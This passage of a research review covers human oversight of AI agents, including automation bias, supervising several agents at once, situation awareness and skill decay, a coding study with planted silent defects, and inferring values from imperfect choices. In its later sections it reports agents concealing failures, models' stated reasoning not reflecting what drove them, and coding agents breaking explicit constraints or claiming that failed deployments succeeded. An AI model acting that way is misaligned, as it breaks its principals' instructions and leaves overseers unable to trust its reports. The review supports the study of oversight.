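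Asking people how many errors they expect to catch would also help show whether they have knowingly accepted the risk of missing some. A developer who expects to catch nearly all dangerous commands but catches one in seven has not done so, though accepting that risk may be reasonable for someone who knows they will miss most of them and has backups.

The older experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can check more when they have a reason to. Mackworth's telephone message improved detection, so the participants must have had some attention to spare. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But Mackworth's warning about the danger zone should also have given participants a reason to look harder, and it did not improve detection.

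The developers who accepted sabotaged code after an explicit warning do not seem to have been rationing their attention sensibly. The monitor had already done most of the work of finding the problem, so a closer look would have taken little effort. The evidence so far suggests that skimming routine requests is often sensible, but many people seem to keep skimming after the situation has changed.

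Even sensible shortcuts may cause harm later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. A person deciding whether to read one more prompt is unlikely to consider this effect.

### One person supervising several agents

Supervising several agents divides the same attention further. Robotics researchers in the early 2000s developed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can keep working. The same calculation applies to software agents:

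fan-out ≈ (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Unattended time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs the person, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can oversee. If each agent works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, fan-out is (10 + 2) / 2, or 6, because the other five can work while one gets its 2 minutes.

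People also need time to remember what an agent was doing. If this takes one minute per visit, attention time rises to 3 minutes and fan-out falls by almost a third, to about 4 (13 / 3).

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that agents need help one at a time and at regular intervals. In practice, two may finish together, and one has to wait. Suppose there are six agents and both times vary randomly, with averages of 10 and 2 minutes, following the exponential distribution standard in simple queueing models. The person is then busy about 81% of the time, and each agent waits an average of nearly 3 minutes before the person gets to it. The six agents get about as much done as 4.8 agents that never had to wait. With the extra minute for regaining context, the average wait rises to more than 6 minutes.

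The person may also fail to notice that an agent is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), who studied people controlling several drones, therefore extended the fan-out formula to include time spent in the queue and delays that arise when the operator loses situation awareness, or track of what is happening and what comes next.

Developers who run several coding agents report these problems. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft who work this way. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. They often started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One could not remember what they had told an agent in another window by the time they got back to it. Another found that reconciling agents' overlapping work took longer than doing the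 tasks one after another would have.

Developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed an immediate response. Some found out only by chance that an agent had stopped and was waiting for an answer.

Surveys based on self-reports suggest that the burden is common. *Mark Cuban's AI agents were supposed to save him time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nearly half of workers who use at least two agents in a typical week spend more than 10% of their working hours coordinating them. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies and linked constant monitoring of AI tools to mental fatigue. According to a summary of the survey in Particle.news' *'AI Brain Fry' Emerges*, workers who did a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than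 those who did less. Perceived productivity rose with up to three tools and declined beyond that.

The survey by Bedard and colleagues cannot show that supervising AI caused the fatigue, because people with heavier workloads may both use more tools and feel more tired. It also counted tools, which are not always agents. Still, the peak at three tools is close to the number the Microsoft developers had settled on. The blogger Pawel Jozefiak, however, describes in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (2026) having more than 50 threads open on some days, and becoming both more productive and more tired.

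A person can also increase fan-out by checking less. If the 2 minutes of attention become 30 seconds, the formula gives 21 agents instead of 6, whether or not the person still catches errors. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce between 34 and 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5, so a person overseeing even one agent that writes continuously has to skim.

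Long and colleagues also tested whether better tools would help. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, once with their usual kind of coding assistant and once with an added system that planned the work, kept records and flagged agents needing attention. With the added system, they completed small assigned tasks 63% faster. The average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and they reported spending less effort keeping track and switching between sessions.

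They did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The experiment did not require anyone to review the code, so it left out much of the attention that real oversight takes.

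## Limits on an overseer's understanding

An overseer can watch an agent closely and still not understand what it has done. Suppose the parent reads every line of the assistant's log and sees that it has moved a client call to Wednesday at five. The log does not show that the client's office closes at half past four, so the parent sees nothing wrong.

The parent lacks what researchers call *situation awareness*. The National Academies committee uses a 1988 definition by human factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen to them next. The parent has perceived the new time but has not understood that it falls outside the client's hours, so they cannot anticipate that nobody will answer. A review by Endsley found 47 studies, in fields including military aviation, in which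 situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who arrange their own week gain situation awareness because each decision makes them look at the facts it depends on. If a machine does the arranging and they only monitor it, they have to seek out those facts deliberately. When the machine fails, they are often slow to take over or do it badly, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

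In a 1995 experiment that the National Academies committee cites, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. After the program failed, participants took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Complacency and poor feedback from the system can contribute to the problem. So can receiving answers instead of working them out, which could affect even someone who watches the system constantly.

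Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, overseers become less aware of critical information and less able to take over. She calls this the "automation conundrum" and cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem can be deadly, but we cannot tell from this count how they compare in number with the accidents that automation prevented.

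People are also bad at noticing when they have lost track of what is happening. A meta-analysis of 37 studies that Endsley cites found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with their measured awareness. People who wrongly feel well informed have no reason to slow down and look for more information. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. Both may be right, since a driver with free hands can look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others.

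### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, already covered much of this, mainly for operators of industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when one happens.

Taking over requires skills that decline without use. Experienced operators bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often.

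Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

Monitoring can be even harder than taking over. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on monitors who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.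 At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

Her operators supervised machines that followed rules written by an engineer. An AI agent's behaviour comes largely from training, and Endsley notes that even the developers of such systems often do not know which features of a situation they respond to. The agent's own account may not help. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and agents' reports concealed failures. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that the reasoning of the most advanced models is becoming harder to observe.

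### Code that looked fine

Programming is convenient for measuring an overseer's understanding because researchers can plant a mistake in a program and see who finds it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) did this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

Each participant completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect and visibly failing code, in an order that varied between participants. Each task came with automatic checks that the code had to pass before the participant could hand it over. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while visibly failing code did not, and a comment explained what was wrong. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

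In one task, the program had to total a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it.

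Participants did something beyond running the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the misses came from not checking at all. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some additional checking | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
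| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect (including one per round without a targeted check) | 10 | 18 |

Participants failed most often in choosing what to check. In 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they saw evidence of the defect but did not understand it, which in Endsley's terms is perception without comprehension. Four of those five were in the first round.

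Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. One participant, who had expected all three to be right, said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement may therefore reflect suspicion as well as practice. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the improvement was statistically reliable for recognising and fixing defects, but not for choosing relevant checks. Participants' confidence did not fall significantly after the feedback.

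The overall rates also depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they checked, which the experiment measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is the visible steps they take to get evidence, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether they found the defect and dealt with it. A company's log of approvals and test runs records behavioural oversight, and in this experiment such a log would have looked good for most of the tasks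 that went wrong.

The measure of effective oversight is somewhat strict because it counts as failures four tasks in which participants recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. Recognising the defect would have been enough if they had only had to decide whether to stop the agent.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high thoroughness ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones.

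Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measures reliably predicted whether they would catch a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code rather than checking it.

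A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits an account from an earlier round of 12 interviews, in which one person said that discovering an AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

But the second figure comes from only six people, and it is surprisingly low. Participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made them more alert and the effect had then worn off, detection should have fallen back to about that level. The fall to 9% suggests that chance or the order of the tasks also contributed, unless one correct answer makes people more trusting than they were at first. The researchers call the result suggestive.

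Real overseers could do better or worse than the participants in this experiment. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, which should have made participants unusually suspicious. But missing a defect had no consequences, and one participant reported making less effort for that reason. A professional reviewing code in a familiar project would also know much more about what could go wrong.

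### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about unused skills to AI agents in general. They argue that good oversight requires knowledge of the work, critical judgement and situation awareness, and that people who hand work to agents have fewer chances to practise these abilities. Without practice the abilities decline, and beginners may never acquire them. As agents do more, their overseers therefore become less able to catch mistakes, especially in the rare and difficult cases where a person is most needed.

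The experiment with the coding agent supports the first premise, that overseers need to know the work. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages mean little, because participants rated their own proficiency and only six were beginners and seven advanced, but one would expect the rate to rise with proficiency.

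The second premise, that people who delegate get less practice, is harder to assess. Almost by definition, they get less practice at the work itself, and one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But checking an agent's work can also be practice, and participants in the experiment got better at it within a single session. They had just seen which of their solutions were wrong, whereas an overseer in ordinary work may never hear about a silent defect they missed. Bainbridge similarly observed that operators develop knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and finding out whether it worked.

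Direct evidence supports the third premise, that unpractised abilities decline, for some abilities more than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it, which is better than Bainbridge's account suggests. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

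In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors at four Polish centres became less able to spot growths during colonoscopies without AI after the centres began using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The result is still more worrying than a survey in which people say they feel rusty, because the study measured what the doctors found.

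Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people's brains show less connectivity while they write essays with a language model. This is weaker support, because people who delegate part of a task will probably think less while doing it, whether or not they could still do the whole task alone later.

None of this evidence comes from tracking people for months as they oversee AI agents and counting the errors they catch. In the coding experiment, frequent users of agents did about as well as others. This is only weak evidence that heavy use doesn't quickly ruin people's judgement, because the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

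One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and learn new skills that make up for the ones they lose. Most programmers cannot write machine code, and few need to. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up.

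The first reply seems right, but a simpler one is that programmers can forget machine code because the software that produces it is so reliable that they hardly ever have to check it, whereas an overseer's job is to check. New skills could replace the old ones only if they helped people find errors, for example by making them better at working out what might fail and designing a test for it. One participant in the coding experiment did this after noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters. But participants with more experience of agentic tools were no better at catching silent defects, while those who knew more Python were. In that small sample, at least, the new skill seems to have depended on the old one.

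The argument is less convincing as a claim about oversight itself. The pilots and doctors lost skills by doing less of the work, but people can oversee an agent and still do some of the work. The National Academies committee cites a 2016 study by Volz and colleagues in which periods of manual work helped people retain their skills. A parent who still plans one week in four by hand will probably remember when the client's office closes.

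## Inferring a person's values from imperfect choices

An AI agent learns a person's values largely from their actions, but people often act while tired, hurried or misinformed. If a parent works during their child's school concert, the agent has to decide whether the parent didn't care about the concert or forgot it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function* that scores outcomes, and an agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This reward function represents the person's values.

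*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's values from their actions. The agent starts with candidate reward functions and a probability for each. It calculates how likely the person's actions would be under each reward function, multiplies that likelihood by the function's starting probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how people choose, usually the noisy-choice model.

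Suppose the parent has to move either the team call or the client meeting. The assistant considers two equally likely sets of values the parent might have. Under the first, moving the call is better by 1 unit of utility. Under the second, moving the client meeting is better by 1 unit. With β = 1, a parent with the first set of values moves the call 73% of the time, and a parent with the second does so 27% of the time. After seeing the parent move the call once, the assistant gives the first set a probability of 73%. After three such choices in a row, the probability is 95%.

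The assistant could copy the parent's choices instead of inferring their values, but it would then have no guidance when a new kind of clash came up. Rane and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees someone avoid spinach at home and can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

In the calendar example, the assistant knew β. If it has to infer β as well, the choices can't determine both β and the utility gap, because they reveal only the product of the two. A choice rate of 73% fits both a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 and a gap of 1 with β = 1. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider this sort of ambiguity harmless, because rescaling all of a person's utilities doesn't change their order of preference.

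If β varies, however, an assistant that assumes it is constant can misjudge what the parent values. Suppose the parent has as much at stake in the evening as in the morning, a gap of 1, but is so tired that β falls to 0.2. The parent will then pick the better option only 55% of the time, and an assistant that assumes β = 1 all day will conclude that the parent cares a fifth as much about evenings as about mornings.

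### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together.

Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The short proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Four explanations therefore fit the parent who worked through the concert. The parent may have wanted to attend and forgotten, or may have wanted to miss it and succeeded. The parent may also want nothing and act purely from habit, or may want to attend but always do the opposite of what serves their goals.

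Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do. The potential harm, measured as regret (how far a course of action falls short of the best one), is also large. If the agent assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

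Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule these explanations out, even though most of them look contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one that does only that. The programs for the contrived explanations are only slightly longer. For example, to say that the parent wants exactly what they do, a programmer only needs to give a score of 1 to each thing the parent does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the highest score. In any reasonable programming language, explanations like this are among the shortest.

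The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer and call this a conjecture.

The most troubling part of their result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the values in the sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it seeks the lowest score instead of the highest, the predicted behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. An agent that prefers simple explanations therefore still cannot tell whether the parent loves the concert or hates it.

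Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about these wants and mistakes, and that the assumptions do not come from observation alone. The best reading of the theorem is that an AI agent needs such assumptions too, and that somebody has to choose them.

### Which assumptions to add

One option is to list the biases a person might have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In their example, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch.

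The model accounts for Alice's route with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café is worth 8. When the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six, the doughnut counts for 4/5, or 0.8, and the café for 8/7, or about 1.1, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café two steps away, the doughnut counts for 4 and the café for only about 2.7.

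Evans and colleagues then gave the model three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. An agent that assumed random errors would infer a preference for doughnuts, but the model gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café, which is too close to half to show much. In a clearer experiment with 120 people, participants who already knew that Alice liked the café rated temptation the best explanation of her detour. But agreement with human judges shows only that the model's inferences match theirs, and both may be wrong about Alice.

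This approach fails if the right bias is not on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after some late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an agent that knows only about impatience might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

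Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person planned moves around a grid, then used it to infer what that person wanted. To get around the theorem, they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also either gave the program the person's goals for some tasks or had it start from the assumption that the person was close to rational.

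The researchers tested 12 kinds of simulated people and measured how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by acting on the values a program inferred from their choices. The agent earned 67% on average when the program assumed people were perfectly rational, and 80% when it assumed they were rational with some random error. When the program learned people's biases instead, the agent earned 86% if the program started by assuming people were close to rational, and 90% if it already knew some of their goals.

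Without the starting assumption or any supplied goals, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet that version was better at predicting what people would do. For a perfectly rational simulated person, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. As the theorem implies, a program can predict someone's choices well while learning almost nothing about what they want.

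Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning a person's biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which only approximates good planning. For a perfectly rational simulated person, a program that calculated near-optimal plans exactly earned 98%, and the networks earned about 87%. But the exact program did very badly with several of the simulated people who made random errors, and it averaged only 72% across all 12 kinds of simulated people. Real people also make random errors, so the results seem more favourable to learning biases than Shah and colleagues concluded.

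An agent could also use evidence other than choices, such as the reasons people give. Giving a reason is itself behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and the agent has to assume that people are mostly honest and know what they value. That assumption is more natural than most, but Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In one study they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Stated reasons can easily rule out the absurd explanations, but they are less useful for deciding between two plausible ones, such as whether the parent stayed at work out of ambition or worry.

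### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model produce only small errors in the inferred values. Researchers mostly study this with simulated people, because they can't check inferred values against a real person's true values.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their values as if their errors were random. The inferred values could be worse than the initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better.

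They also found that a person's bias can help an agent infer their values if the agent models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars regardless of what they valued, so the agent learned almost nothing about their values from watching them. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while other short-sighted drivers merged. After watching the most short-sighted drivers, the agent typically gave their true preferences a probability of about 50%, up from 25% before.

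Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A parent who always picks the best slot shows which slot is best, but not by how much. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove related results in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* about people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If an agent knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best by copying the latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. If the person's choices settle into the noisy-choice pattern and the agent knows β, it can work out those values from how often the person picks each option.

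*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in an agent's model of a person can cause a large error in the values it infers. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, there is always a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose actions mislead the agent badly. The squared error in the inferred values can exceed half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues think this case is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to differ from the model in exactly the actions that the agent happened to observe.

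The good news is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when behaviour determines the values more precisely. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

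The researchers checked the pattern with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The agent had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an agent that assumed skilled play could easily put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers made the agent's model more like the real players, the agent's error fell steadily. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the "real player" was a program trained to imitate all 10 people together, and the only value to infer was a single position.

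Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity typically holds, and assume that one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. If the parent values the concert 0.01 more than work, and the agent infers that the parent values it 0.01 less, the numbers are very close but the agent has the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values.

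Their measure is better for alignment because it concerns what an agent would do with the values it has inferred. But their definition of robustness requires a guarantee for every reward function under consideration. A few unusual cases can make a model fail, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary human mistakes would badly mislead an agent.

### When the person teaches

In the work described so far, the agent learns from a person who acts as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the person and the agent as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and a goal that only the person knows. The agent starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as they play. Both benefit when the agent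 knows more about the goal, so the agent has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to make it clear.

In the original version of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, the best strategies require both players to be rational and to coordinate perfectly before they start. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way of solving the game that also allows for a person who is not fully rational. The person must still know the goal, and the goal stays fixed, so someone who has not made up their mind doesn't fit the game very well.

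*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) added a theory of how people teach. The person considers what the agent will learn from each action (*pedagogic*), and the agent interprets the actions knowing this (*pragmatic*). Listeners do something similar when they work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker could have said but didn't.

In one example, a person in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. The person could add spinach, which belongs only in the salad, but waits. A literal robot assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it fails to correct its mistake. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

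The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on why the person chose it. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies in which each fits the other. The person still makes noisy choices, but the utility of an action now includes its effect on the robot's beliefs. They compared this with standard inverse reinforcement learning in a kitchen with four recipes:

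| Simulated person | Correct recipe, standard method | Correct recipe, pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped a great deal unless the person was very erratic. But the simulated people taught exactly as the robot expected, and real people may not. More than one convention can also work. If a person has a red button and a blue button, "blue means fetch the blue object" works, but so does "blue means fetch the red object", provided both sides expect it.

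Fisac and colleagues also assumed that the person can tell what the robot currently believes, and they treated any misjudgements as noise in the person's choices. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (AAAI 2026), Li, Shi and colleagues instead explicitly model how the person estimates the robot's beliefs. Their simulated person keeps 100 guesses about those beliefs, gives more weight to the ones that best predict what the robot does, and replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. The person can then choose each action to address what the robot seems to have misunderstood.

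Li and colleagues varied the person's rationality, β, in a simulated kitchen. At β = 0.5, the person acted so randomly that the robot's beliefs never settled. At higher values, the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs came to match the real ones after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. A match did not guarantee that the robot was right, since a person can know that the robot expects salad and still want soup. The robot was more confident of the person's true preference at β = 5 than at β = 10, even though the match took longer.

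They infer that highly rational people are worse at teaching. This is possible, but they did not measure teaching, and the perfectly rational person did best in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task. Another possible explanation is that very consistent choices reveal less about every option except the favourite. A difference between two settings in one simulated kitchen, averaged over 10 runs, is not enough to decide between these explanations.

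Both models also assume that the person has enough attention to consider what the agent believes. A parent who approves a plan after a three-second glance is not trying to teach the assistant anything, but a pragmatic assistant might still take the approval as a deliberate signal that every meeting in the plan is in the right place.

### When the agent and the person think in different concepts

Rane and colleagues argue that an agent cannot learn someone's values without knowing which concepts they use to think about the situation. They imagine a person standing in a bike lane without realising what it is. An agent that assumes the person recognises the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

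Conversely, the agent may lack a category that the person uses. The parent refuses every call at a quarter past three because of the school run. If the assistant represents calls only by time and attendees, it may infer that the parent dislikes mid-afternoon calls. It will then keep the slot free throughout the August holidays, and schedule a call during the school run on the day when school finishes at noon.

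Rane and colleagues assume that the person plans with a simplified model of the world, called a *construal*, which the agent tries to infer together with the person's values. They also give an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by ignoring construals. The limit grows with the difference between the person's model and the real world, and with γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small error in the person's model can matter far more in long-term plans.

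The test used mazes containing solid blocks, some with pale notches that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers knew about the notches, while others treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred a pink goal but didn't know about the notches, so it reached that goal in only one of three mazes and settled for a yellow one in the other two. A standard agent confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while an agent that also considered how the walker construed the maze correctly chose pink.

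Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly chose pink, and in each of the three easier cases, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the agent that considered construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard agent, but four cases are too few for the correlations to mean much. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that most people can allow for someone else's simplified view when they know about it.

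The experiment covers only the first kind of mismatch, in which the person misses something the agent can see. The successful agent's task was made easier because the researchers had told it which feature a walker might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. An assistant with no concept of a school run faces an even harder problem, because the true explanation is not among the candidates it compares.

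## How language-model agents misread instructions

A language model has been trained on many descriptions of school runs, and the parent can tell it about this one. That makes the agent's task much easier than inferring values from behaviour alone. But people's instructions are short, so the agent has to work out what was left unsaid.

Suppose the parent types "set up lunch with the client next week" without giving a day or place. The omission does no harm if the agent asks about it or guesses well. But the agent may choose a plausible default, such as Wednesday at half past twelve near the office, which would suit most people but not a parent who works from home on Wednesdays. It may also lose track of something the parent said earlier, such as "keep Wednesdays free this month".

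### What developers object to

In the largest study of these errors in real use, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass cut the 29,896 candidates to 16,118 by discarding those the logs did not support. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

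GPT-5.4 then labelled the episodes, giving some more than one label. In 38%, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In 27% it had misread the developer's intention, and in 23% it had reported its own work inaccurately, for example by saying that a failed deployment had succeeded.

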